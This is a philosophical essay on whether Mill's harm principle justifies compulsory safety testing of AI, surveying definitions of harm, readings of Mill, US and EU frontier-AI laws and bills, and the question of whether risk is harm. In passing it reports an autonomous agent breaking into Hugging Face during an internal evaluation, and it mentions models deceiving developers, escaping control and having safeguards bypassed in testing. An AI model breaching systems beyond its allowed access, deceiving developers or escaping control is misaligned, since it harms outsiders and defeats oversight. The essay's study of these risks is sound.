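# Whether the harm principle can justify compulsory safety testing of AI systems

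## What does the harm principle forbid the state to do?

A compulsory testing law forbids a company to release a new AI model until evaluators have examined it for dangerous abilities. Some of the models it delays would never have hurt anyone, but a company that releases one untested still faces a penalty.

The harm principle forbids the state to coerce a competent adult for any purpose except "to prevent harm to others". The adult's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill set out the principle in *On Liberty* (1859), and it is the best-known liberal answer to the question of when coercion is justified. Mill exempts children from the principle, and he applies it to the pressure of public opinion as well as to the law.

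A law that requires safety testing is a form of legal coercion. Nils Holtug's *The harm principle* (2002) uses "coercion" in its ordinary sense, which covers legal penalties, confiscation and taxes that the taxpayer has not agreed to, but not a campaign to inform smokers about the risks of smoking. Holtug would also count a rule that hospitals turn away patients who refuse to become organ donors, even though the hospitals only leave those patients untreated. A government that fines AI developers therefore coerces them, while one that only publishes safety advice does not. A government that withholds something developers badly need may also be coercing them.

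The harm principle counts only harm to others, so on Mill's view the state has no reason to stop a man from drinking himself ill. It does have a reason when his drinking leads him to break a definite obligation to someone else, such as a debt.

Paternalism means overriding a person's choice for their own good. Hard paternalism overrides a competent adult's informed and voluntary choice, while soft paternalism steps in only where the choice is uninformed, pressured or otherwise not voluntary. Mill imagines a man about to walk onto an unsafe bridge. If the man does not know of the danger, someone may hold him back long enough to warn him, because he wants to cross the river and not fall into it. Once he knows and still wants to cross, stopping him would be hard paternalism, which Mill rules out. Partly because of cases like this one, the political philosopher Ben Saunders argues in *Reformulating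 Mill's Harm Principle* that Mill should have spoken of harm without the sufferer's consent, whether it falls on the person acting or on others.

### What the principle limits

Saunders, following earlier commentators, treats the harm principle as a limit on the state's reasons for interfering, although Mill sometimes writes as if it protected a class of private actions from any legal interference. On Saunders's reading, the state may ban fireworks during a drought because sparks set fire to other people's roofs, but not because fireworks are vulgar or because the person lighting them might lose a finger. Likewise, a state has a reason Mill would accept for holding back an AI model if the model could help someone shut down a hospital's computers, but not if its only objection is that the model writes tasteless prose.

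Holtug imagines police who arrest innocent people they take for terrorists, having failed to investigate properly. A harm principle based only on the state's aims would permit these arrests, because the police aim to prevent harm, and hardly any defender of the principle wants that. Aims are also hard to establish, since members of a parliament that bans cloning may have voted for the ban for many different reasons. Holtug therefore prefers to ask whether the coercion will in fact prevent harm to others or reduce the risk of it. Applied to AI, his version would not justify a law whose tests find nothing, however sincere the concern for safety, but it could permit a law whose tests work even if some legislators backed it to hinder a foreign competitor.

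Preventing harm is also necessary but not sufficient to justify coercion. Mill holds that only "damage, or probability of damage, to the interests of others" can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. Whoever wins a contested post leaves the other candidates worse off, yet Mill thinks society should not interfere, because open competition serves people better overall. Elsewhere he allows that enforcing a duty can do more damage than it prevents. Holtug adds that coercion has to be necessary, or at least morally better than the alternatives, so a state that could stop someone by asking politely should do that instead.

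Evidence that testing prevents some harm would only make a testing law eligible for justification under the harm principle. Its supporters would still have to show that milder measures fall short and that the law is proportionate, meaning that it restricts liberty no more than the harm it prevents warrants.

### What counts as harm

Bodily injury clearly counts as harm. *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, on The Victorian Web, points out that Mill also counted theft and unwarranted invasions of liberty, and once these are included it is hard to set a limit that does not seem arbitrary. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian critic of Mill, thought no such limit existed and called the attempt to separate acts that concern only oneself from acts that concern others "altogether fallacious and unfounded". The usual reply, which goes back to the Mill scholar John Rees, is that many things affect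 other people without affecting their interests. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, gives the example of someone who hears an attack on their deepest convictions. The experience may be distressing, but on Waldron's reading of Mill nobody has an interest in avoiding it.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the most influential modern definition of harm in *Harm to Others* (1984). On his definition, one person harms another by setting back that person's interests in a way that also wrongs him or her. A trespasser who crosses an empty field and leaves no trace wrongs the owner but does not harm him, because the owner's interests are not set back. A baker who loses customers to a better baker suffers a setback but is not harmed, because nobody has wronged him.

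The wrongfulness condition soon matters when the harm principle is applied to AI. A thief who uses a model to empty a pensioner's bank account harms the pensioner under any definition. If a translator loses her clients to a translation model, her interests have suffered, but whether anyone has harmed her in Feinberg's sense depends on whether she had a right to keep the clients. In *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Saunders argues that Mill would have described her case differently, because for Mill the loser in a fair competition does suffer harm, but society has good reason to allow it.

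Holtug doubts that any definition of harm can make the principle usable. A usable principle has to protect what liberals have traditionally used it to protect, such as gay relationships and in vitro fertilisation, even though these upset some people. If harm is a loss of well-being and well-being consists in pleasant states of mind, then a neighbour's disgust is a harm, and the principle does not protect conduct that disgusts others. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a gay couple harms the neighbour who wants them to stop. Counting only desires about one's own life does not help, since the neighbour's desire not to feel disgusted is about his own life.

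A minimum level of severity looks more promising. But any fixed line is arbitrary, so Holtug suggests a sliding one, on which heavier coercion needs a larger harm to justify it. Even that fails, he argues, because small harms add up. A hundred people in pain just below the line surely matter as much as one person just above it, two hundred in slightly milder pain matter as much as those hundred, and so on down, until faint distress spread over enough people counts for as much as real suffering. Holtug's example is Salman Rushdie's novel *The Satanic Verses*. By this arithmetic the offence it gave to a very large number of Muslims could permit a ban. (The argument assumes that one can chain such comparisons together, which the philosopher Larry Temkin disputes.)

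It is also unclear what to compare the victim's situation with. Most people would say that an event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you would otherwise have been. By that measure, a stranger who declines to buy you a Caribbean cruise harms you, and the state could tax him to pay for it. One could reply that only actions count as harm, not omissions, but then a doctor who withholds antibiotics from a dying patient for no reason harms nobody.

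Feinberg's condition of wrongfulness is meant to exclude such cases. Holtug finds that it does not yield a plausible version of the principle either, and the political philosopher Collis Tahzib explains the worry in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*. If we must know what people have a right to before we can tell who has been harmed, then the theory of rights settles the question and "harm" is only a label for the result. Feinberg conceded that without supplementary criteria the principle is a "mere empty receptacle". Tahzib illustrates the problem with the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that people harm others when they deny them what they are due. On that view, an inquisitor who believed that everyone is due protection from damnation could defend heresy trials as harm prevention, unless we require the underlying theory to be at least minimally plausible. Some critics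 go further and say that the principle has collapsed, because nearly everyone can now state a case in terms of harm.

I think the dispute over what counts as harm affects AI testing less than one might fear, if the tests look for the right things. Deaths from an engineered pathogen, stolen savings and a sabotaged power grid are harms on every definition that Holtug considers, so a law that tests models for the ability to cause them need not wait for philosophers to settle the dispute. The dispute would matter for a law that tested models for offensive output or for their effect on translators' incomes.

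### Whose conduct may the law restrict?

Many countries require regular car inspections. Suppose an owner skips hers, although her brakes, tyres and lights are in perfect order, and drives for a year without hitting anyone. Does the harm principle forbid the state to fine her?

Mill's interpreters have disagreed since the 1970s about cases like that of a careful car owner fined for skipping a compulsory inspection. On the harmful-conduct reading, which D. G. Brown proposed in 1972, the law may restrict only conduct that itself harms others, so it seems the state may not fine her. On the harm-prevention reading, which David Lyons offered as an alternative in 1979, the law may restrict any conduct, harmful or not, if doing so prevents harm to others. Inspections take cars with failing brakes off the road, but they can do so only if the owners of good cars turn up too, since nobody knows beforehand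 which cars are unsafe. The harm-prevention reading therefore allows the state to fine her.

Brown's side can quote Mill's statement that there is no room for interference when a person's conduct affects nobody else's interests. Lyons's side can cite his examples. Mill thinks the state may compel people to testify in court and to carry out easy rescues, even though a witness who stays at home did not commit the crime and a passer-by did not push the drowning man into the water. Mill explains these cases by saying that one can cause harm by doing nothing. That claim is contested, but the harm-prevention reading does not depend on it. Saunders also points to Mill's list of what people owe to society, which includes not only avoiding injury to one another's interests but also doing a fair share of the work and making a fair share of the sacrifices needed to protect society and its members. A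 duty to bring in one's car fits quite comfortably in that list.

In 1870 Mill testified to a Royal Commission against the Contagious Diseases Acts, which let the authorities compulsorily examine prostitutes to limit the spread of venereal disease. He objected on grounds of personal liberty, and complained that the Acts targeted the women although their male clients were the ones infecting people who had never consented to the risk. Mark Tunick, a recent defender of Brown's reading, infers that Mill would let the law restrict only those who directly cause harm. Saunders replies that, according to the transcript, Mill said the state should examine both sexes if it examined anyone, and the men if it examined only one. Someone who thought the state could interfere only with direct causes of harm would have ruled out examining the women at all.

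I find that reply convincing against Tunick, but it does not establish Lyons's reading, and Saunders does not claim that it does. An intermediate position would let the law restrict anyone whose conduct is part of the chain of events that leads to harm. What Mill told a commission in 1870 also does not settle which version of the principle is right.

The choice matters for AI because skipping a test injures no one by itself. Any harm comes later, from the release of the model and what people do with it, and a company that skips every test and then releases a harmless model has hurt nobody. Taken strictly, then, the harmful-conduct reading forbids the state to punish the omission. Its defenders can soften it, since Mill accepts interference where there is only a risk of harm. Laws also have to deal in types of conduct, so a law may forbid a harmless act if acts of that type tend to cause harm.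 The result then depends on how the type is described. A motorist whose brakes are good but unchecked would break a ban on driving with unchecked brakes, but not a ban on driving with bad brakes. Similarly, a developer can be described as releasing a safe product, or as releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) without knowing what it can do. On this reading, the case for compulsory testing works only if the second description is the one that counts and releasing a model in ignorance counts as endangering other people.

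There is a precedent of sorts in food law. Holtug sees the harm principle reflected in the European Union's rules on genetically modified food, which producers may sell only after a favourable assessment of the risks to health and the environment. *Are current EU policies on GMOs justified?*, a later philosophical paper, concludes that arguments from risk can support some scheme of authorisation before release, though not necessarily the EU's existing one.

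On the harm-prevention reading, a duty to test is much easier to defend. Its supporters have to show that the tests prevent enough harm to others to justify the burden of testing, not that a developer who skips them has endangered anyone. But the same reasoning could justify much more coercion. Holtug observes that if the person coerced need not be the source of the harm, the state could perhaps conscript soldiers or make people give blood for haemophiliacs. It could then also order a security researcher who has never built a model to spend her summer testing other people's. Mill's wording may limit this, since he says each person owes "his share" of the burden. The researcher could reasonably ask why so much of it should fall on her and so little on the companies that profit from the models.

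## What would a testing law compel, and whose freedom would it limit?

How much a testing law limits freedom depends on what it requires. California requires the largest AI companies only to publish a safety plan and follow it. A bill that reached the US Senate in December 2026 would bar them from releasing a new model until the government approves it.

Nearly all such measures apply only to frontier models. Nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it has been trained and tested, so lawmakers identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's law and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, both set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetical operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many, carries "systemic risk".

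Computation is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained to design toxins falls below the threshold, while a huge but harmless model exceeds it. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computation, yet the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it.

Before a model is released, a pre-deployment evaluation tests what it can do and what it tends to do. Testers might ask the model to break into a replica of a company's network or find the mistake in a protocol for growing a virus. They often switch off the model's safeguards first to see what it could do for a user who had got past them, then switch them back on and try to get past them. They also watch for signs that the model deceives its developers. Whether the whole scheme is proportionate depends on how far anyone can trust the results, which is a separate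 question.

The FRONTIER Act is concerned with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that public sources do not, carried out an attack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The definition also leaves out offensive output and translators' lost incomes, so the bill avoids the hardest disputes about what counts as harm.

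The words "single incident" do exclude some risks, though. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, found that the state laws had this limit and an earlier draft did not. The July text has it. Suppose a model helps thieves steal $2,000 from each of a million people. The damage comes to $2 billion, but the definition doesn't cover the risk of these thefts unless a court treats them as one incident. The law therefore leaves out the small harms that Holtug worries will add up.

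### From a published plan to a licence

The mildest duty is to publish a safety plan that the company writes itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly compliance audits by outsiders from 2028, according to *United States*, a guide for companies by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. All three let the company decide what result should stop a release. A compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its plan, which is easy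 to do if the plan is weak.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports signs of a consensus around published frameworks. It also notes that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once argued publicly for licensing.

A law can go further and make the company test its model, as the EU's AI Act does for models with systemic risk. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and must reduce the risks they find. These duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company that neglects them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can examine a model itself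 or appoint experts to do it. If it has grounds to step in, it can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

A company that tests its own product has a reason to find nothing wrong, so the FRONTIER Act adds outside examiners as companies get bigger. Anyone who has trained a model above the bill's threshold would have to publish a report on each new one. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would also have to publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an auditor each year to check that they do. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would have to retain a government-licensed "independent verification organisation" and give it access to records, staff and systems. This organisation would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards are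 adequate. The bill would fine a company up to $1 million a day for shutting the examiners out or withholding its own reports, but it lists no fine for a bad assessment.

The bill's standard for adequate safeguards is open to objection under the harm principle. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass while leaving strangers in considerable danger. Proportionality does require lawmakers to count what people lose when a model stays off the market, but the bill's standard also lets benefits to users offset deaths among people who never agreed to the risk.

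In October 2026 the press obtained a rival draft bill by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It too would make developers test their models and admit outside evaluators. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that the draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects auditors would then compete to be cheap and undemanding.

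An order to stop a model is a heavier measure, and the two texts differ over whether the government needs a judge's approval first. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Defying an order would bring fines of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would instead have to persuade a federal judge, so the model would stay available until the judge ruled. Hashim adds that the judge would have to consider how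 an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complains that the draft doesn't require the judge to consider how the public would be harmed without one. Anthropic has since promised to revise the draft, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The most restrictive measure is a licence. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December 2026, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that the law should require independent monitors inside every AI company. A similar 2025 Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would force developers to give the government their most powerful models for testing before selling them,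 according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

If the state requires a licence, a developer cannot release a model until an official approves it, whereas a state that can only issue stop orders has to act to prevent the release. An understaffed or hostile licensing office can therefore hold back a harmless product by not answering. The FRONTIER Act's registration rule differs from such a licence. A large developer could not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, but the statement covers such things as owners and addresses, and the bill gives the department no safety grounds for rejecting one.

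Even so, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act as tougher than the MONITOR Act. The draft, by two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before release and before internal use, set safety standards that models must meet, and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities. Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Most of the draft's provisions would start only after 18 months. Ranking laws by their form therefore only partly shows how much they restrict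 companies, because a licence with lenient conditions can restrict a company less than strict standards without a licence.

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties of the same kind. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with her, has not signed on.

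The White House accord of September 2026, signed by President Trump and the heads of six companies, compels nobody on paper. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), calls it voluntary and says that it focuses on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. In early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force gave developers until 31 December to hire their outside auditors. Because no statute backs the accord, a company that misses the deadline would break its promise without breaking the law.

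How freely a company can refuse is less clear. In June the government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Holtug's account of coercion can cover a government that withholds something people badly need, and a request from a government with this record may come close to that. If the request is coercive, the harm principle applies to it as it would to a statute. Companies would also be worse off than under a statute, which at least gives them published criteria and a right of appeal.

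| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main duty | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Law, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | No special power |
| New York | Law, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | No special power |
| Illinois | Law, audits from 2028 | Publish a safety plan; yearly compliance audit | No special power |
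| EU AI Act | Law, enforceable since August 2026 | Test one's own model and reduce risks | European Commission |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Hire outside auditors | No legal power |
| Anthropic's draft | Draft, under revision | Test; admit registered evaluators | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill; revised version out | Publish a plan; the largest admit licensed examiners | Commerce Secretary |
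| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Admit government evaluators; meet federal standards | Commerce Secretary |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Get approval before release | Nobody may release without approval |

### Mill on sellers and buyers

Mill discusses the freedom of sellers in the last chapter of *On Liberty*. "Trade is a social act", he writes, and whoever sells goods to the public affects other people's interests and so comes under society's authority. Mill was a committed free trader, but he defended free trade because competition gives people cheap and good products, not because the harm principle requires it. He thought that every restriction on sellers is bad insofar as it is a restraint, but that such restrictions are wrong only when they fail to achieve their purpose. He thought the state could plainly impose some controls in principle, including measures against adulterated goods and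 rules to protect workers in dangerous jobs.

Some restrictions on trade do raise a question of liberty. Mill's examples include the Maine Law, which banned the sale of alcohol, China's ban on importing opium, and limits on selling poisons. The limits on poisons also raise the question of whether the state may act before a crime is committed. These laws all aim to make a product hard or impossible to get, and Mill objects to them because they limit the buyer's freedom, not the seller's.

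Libertarians think Mill concedes too much. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) argues that the state has no more right to forbid an exchange between consenting adults than any other consensual act. A developer who accepts this will see the testing law itself, as well as its effects on customers, as an infringement of liberty. But the argument covers only the people who make the exchange. If a model helps its buyer poison a reservoir, the people who drink from it have not consented to the sale.

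Mill also discusses licences, and he accepts some restrictions but rejects others. He would let the state restrict the sale of drink for consumption on the premises to people of known good conduct, and withdraw the licence of a publican who repeatedly connives at breaches of the peace. He would not let it limit the number of pubs to make drinking harder. He also thinks that letting governments bar people from a profession for lack of qualifications would give them "too dangerous a power". Instead, they should examine whoever applies and certify those who pass, leaving the public to decide how much the certificate is worth.

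Applied to AI, Mill's remarks on pubs support a licence that depends on danger to others and count against one that officials use to ration AI. His remarks on professions favour something closer to California's approach, where companies publish information for the public to judge. But a pupil or client chooses the teacher or lawyer and can ask to see a certificate, while the neighbours of a rowdy pub don't choose the risk they bear. Victims of a cyberattack are in the neighbours' position, so the pub seems the better comparison.

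### The developer, the researcher, the publisher and the user

A company has the weakest claim to protection under the harm principle, which protects competent adults, because a corporation is not one. Coercing a company does restrict its founders, staff and investors, but mainly in what they may sell, and Mill defends that freedom on economic grounds rather than by the harm principle. The cost of testing still affects whether the law is proportionate. The FRONTIER Act reserves its heavier duties for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, which can presumably afford an auditor.

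Companies have one argument that Mill would have taken seriously, which is that a testing law gives the state more power. He warned against "the great evil of adding unnecessarily to its power". A government that can hold back a model because it is dangerous can also hold one back because its maker has annoyed the president. Anthropic has reason to worry about this, since the administration banned it from the Pentagon in February. Hashim reads its draft bill as an attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive. That may well be its motive, but the bill's safeguards would protect its rivals as much as Anthropic. The risk of abuse is a good reason to include judges, deadlines and written reasons in a testing law, but not to reject testing.

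Mill's remarks on trade don't cover a researcher who trains a model and sells nothing, and Mill prized free inquiry. Most academics will never come near the thresholds, but the lowest tier of the FRONTIER Act has no revenue test, so a university consortium that trained a large enough model would have to publish a report when it deployed the model and report serious incidents. Stop orders could apply to development as well as release. A rule that made companies wait before using a powerful new model to develop its successor would restrict research directly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

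Research on a model can nevertheless hurt outsiders before anyone releases it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the break-in began during an internal evaluation and involved an unreleased model. Lieu's bill, introduced two days after the disclosure, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident, but only for systems that companies offer to others and only if the incident happens outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach would have met neither condition. The breach is also awkward for supporters of compulsory testing because the test itself caused the damage, and a state that orders companies to run dangerous tests takes on some responsibility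 for how they run them.

Someone who publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, lets anyone run, study and alter the model without asking permission. The model is often given away, but a gift can affect other people's interests as much as a sale can. The liberty at stake is considerable, because it includes the freedom of everyone who would have worked with the model. The case for testing first is also considerable, because a company can switch off a model it offers through its own servers, but nobody can call back weights that thousands of people have copied. The FRONTIER Act reflects this by counting the release of weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. The bill is less clear about whether someone who downloads a model above the threshold and adjusts it slightly also becomes a frontier developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a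 person who modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used for the original.

The user is in the position of Mill's buyer. A duty to publish test results takes nothing from her, and if she can read them it helps her choose. A duty to test delays her access, perhaps by weeks. When officials block a model altogether, she loses it, as Anthropic's customers did for nearly three weeks in June. But such an order differs in purpose from the Maine Law, which was meant to stop people drinking. A stop order under the FRONTIER Act has to rest on an imminent risk of mass death, injury or damage, and it must state the conditions for ending it. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to outlaw superintelligence permanently is closer to the Maine Law. So would be a law that withheld a companion chatbot from adults because it is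 bad for them, though Mill's exemption for children leaves room for stricter rules when they are the users.

Some broader schemes include conditions that are harder to justify by the same test. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) lists approval for high-risk systems among the conditions, along with union and public-interest seats on company boards and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on. There may be good reasons for the board seats and the ownership ban, but they would not obviously prevent a model from hurting someone. A supporter who relies on the harm principle would have to show how each of them would.

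### Is releasing a model a form of speech?

Mill gave opinions more protection than goods, so the case for compulsory testing under his principle depends heavily on which of the two a model resembles. One objection to a testing law is that model weights and the code that runs them are information, and publishing information is expression. On this view, a rule that nobody may publish until an official agrees is a prior restraint, which stops expression in advance instead of punishing abuses later. American courts are especially hostile to such rules.

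Some case law supports the objection. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, and it counted posting the source code online as export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges agreed with him that the code was expressive and the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) another appeal court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

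Programmers read source code, but hardly anyone reads a file of several hundred billion numbers to learn what its author thinks. People mostly download weights to run the model. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a case about a program that unlocked DVDs, an appeal court accepted that code is speech but allowed the state to regulate what it does. That reasoning suits a ready-made hacking tool better than it suits a scientist who publishes weights so that colleagues can study them, and a court could reasonably protect her more strongly.

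Others point to the model's output, which looks like speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to hold that a chatbot's words are speech. The legal scholars Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had argued in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that the constitution protects such output, partly because users have a right to receive it. Mill likewise objected to some limits on sales because they restrict the buyer's freedom. If the three scholars are right, a law that tested models for their political opinions would be censorship. But a test of whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a hospital's network measures a capability, even though the model does it by writing text.

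Mill's limit on speech only partly supports compulsory testing. He would let a newspaper claim that corn dealers starve the poor, but would let the state punish someone who shouted it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Releasing a model to the whole world looks more like publishing the newspaper, since there is no mob ready to act. But a dangerous model can also give each user individual help in causing harm, which a newspaper does not. Mill's example concerns incitement rather than assistance, so it does not settle whether the state may require testing.

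The speech objection also upsets the ranking from mild to severe. A duty to publish a safety plan is a light burden, but it forces a company to speak, and American courts sometimes object to that. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeal court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media platforms report how they define and handle hate speech. Safety plans are easier to defend because they cover how a company tests a product, not its views on contested speech. Yet a law that only made companies hand their models to testers in private, though more intrusive, could escape the objection entirely.

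For stop orders and licences, the closest precedent is film censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the US Supreme Court allowed a state to require films to pass a censor only if the censor bore the burden of proof, decided quickly, and went to court itself to stop a film from being shown. Anthropic's draft would satisfy the last condition, because the department has to go to the judge. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing, but the order already binds the company, which has to start the challenge itself. If courts treated models like films, a licensing law like the MONITOR Act would need a short deadline for officials and a duty to go to a judge whenever they refuse a licence.

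## Is exposing other people to a risk a way of harming them?

Most AI models released so far have caused no catastrophe, and most future ones probably won't either. The case for compulsory testing rests on the chance that one of them will. A developer could use the harm principle to oppose a testing law by arguing that exposing people to a risk of harm does not in itself harm them.

Philosophers discuss this question through cases in which the danger comes to nothing. In *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, Bowen (2022) imagines a woman who enters her sleeping housemate's room and plays Russian roulette on her. The gun doesn't fire, the housemate sleeps on, and the woman never does it again. If the housemate later finds out, she may lie awake at night, buy a lock or move out, but those harms come from finding out. Bowen is interested in pure risk, which never leads to injury and which the person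 at risk never notices. Hardly anyone doubts that the woman behaved atrociously, but philosophers disagree about whether she harmed her housemate.

A company would similarly expose people to a risk without injuring them if it released an untested model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent and, by luck, no novice ever asked it to.

### Does a lucky escape count as harm?

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that exposing someone to a risk harms them. As Bowen reconstructs her argument, it starts from the fact that people want not to be at risk. If a person's life goes worse when she doesn't get what she wants, then the woman with the gun made her housemate's life worse, whether or not the housemate knew about the risk.

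Finkelstein has to specify which wants count. A man who doesn't know he is allergic to cherries may want a slice of cherry pie, but getting it does him no good. It seems better to ask what he would want if he knew the facts. But someone who knew all the facts would also know whether the gun was going to fire, so there would be no risk left to avoid. Bowen thinks Finkelstein can avoid this problem. If the allergy flares up half the time, the man can know that and decline the pie because of it, without knowing whether it would flare up today.

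Bowen's own objection is that people want to avoid risk because they want to avoid injury. He compares them to a skier who hopes for snow, gets it, and then stays at home. The snow does him no good, because he wanted it only for skiing. Likewise, the housemate wants nobody to point a gun at her because she doesn't want to be shot. Nobody shot her, so on this objection the risk did not harm her.

Bowen adds an objection to any theory that counts risk as harm. Suppose an electric shock has a badness of 100, and one person has a 50% chance of receiving it and another a 25% chance. If risk harms people in proportion to its probability, the first suffers a harm of 50 and the second a harm of 25 even when neither gets the shock. If both get it, their totals are 150 and 125, yet surely they have suffered equally. Finkelstein replies that the harm of the shock absorbs the harm of the risk, so both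 end up at 100. Bowen answers that the same shock would then have made one person worse off by 50 and the other by 75.

Another dispute is about what a probability is. Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, also denies that pure risk is harmful. In one of his examples, a lottery machine will fire a gun at a man on a park bench if it draws ball 13 out of twenty. Someone who can predict the draw perfectly sees that a different ball will come up. A guardian of the man's interests who knew this would pay nothing to remove the risk, although one would normally pay to remove a harm. Stefánsson, in *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm*, replies that in this example there is no risk to remove. He takes the probability of an event to be the degree of belief of an ideal reasoner who knows as much about it as anyone could. If perfect prediction is possible, the probability of ball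 13 was always zero. If it isn't, the risk was real and, like the temperature outside, could affect people's interests whether or not they knew about it.

Stefánsson's reply works, but it makes the claim that risk is harm less useful to lawmakers, who can only go by what people know at the time. Suppose an ideal reasoner could have foreseen that nobody would misuse a certain model. Then the company that released it untested exposed nobody to any risk in Stefánsson's sense, even if it acted recklessly.

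Stephen Perry, in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights*, defends a refined version of the claim that risk is not in itself harm. Much of the debate about his view concerns an English case, *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987). A thirteen-year-old boy injured his hip when he fell from a tree, and the hospital took five days to discover the injury, which left him disabled. Prompt treatment would have saved the joint in about one in four patients with such an injury. The lower courts awarded the boy a quarter of full damages, but the House of Lords gave him nothing for the lost chance, because the fall had probably ruined the joint already. On Perry's side of the argument, "one in four" describes a group of patients. The boy himself either had enough blood vessels left for treatment to work or he didn't, and if he didn't, the delay made no difference to his disability.

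This reasoning applies less well to an AI model than to a hip. Whether a model can design a nerve agent is a fact about it before release, like the state of the boy's blood vessels, and a test may reveal it. But whether anyone will ask it to depends partly on choices that people have not yet made, so no test at release could settle whether the model will lead to harm. Perry's view also creates a problem for anyone who holds the harmful-conduct reading of Mill. Placani (2017) reports in *When the Risk of Harm Harms* that Perry thinks imposing a risk may wrong someone without harming them. If so, a state that may restrict only harmful conduct seems unable to forbid a wrong as blatant as the roulette.

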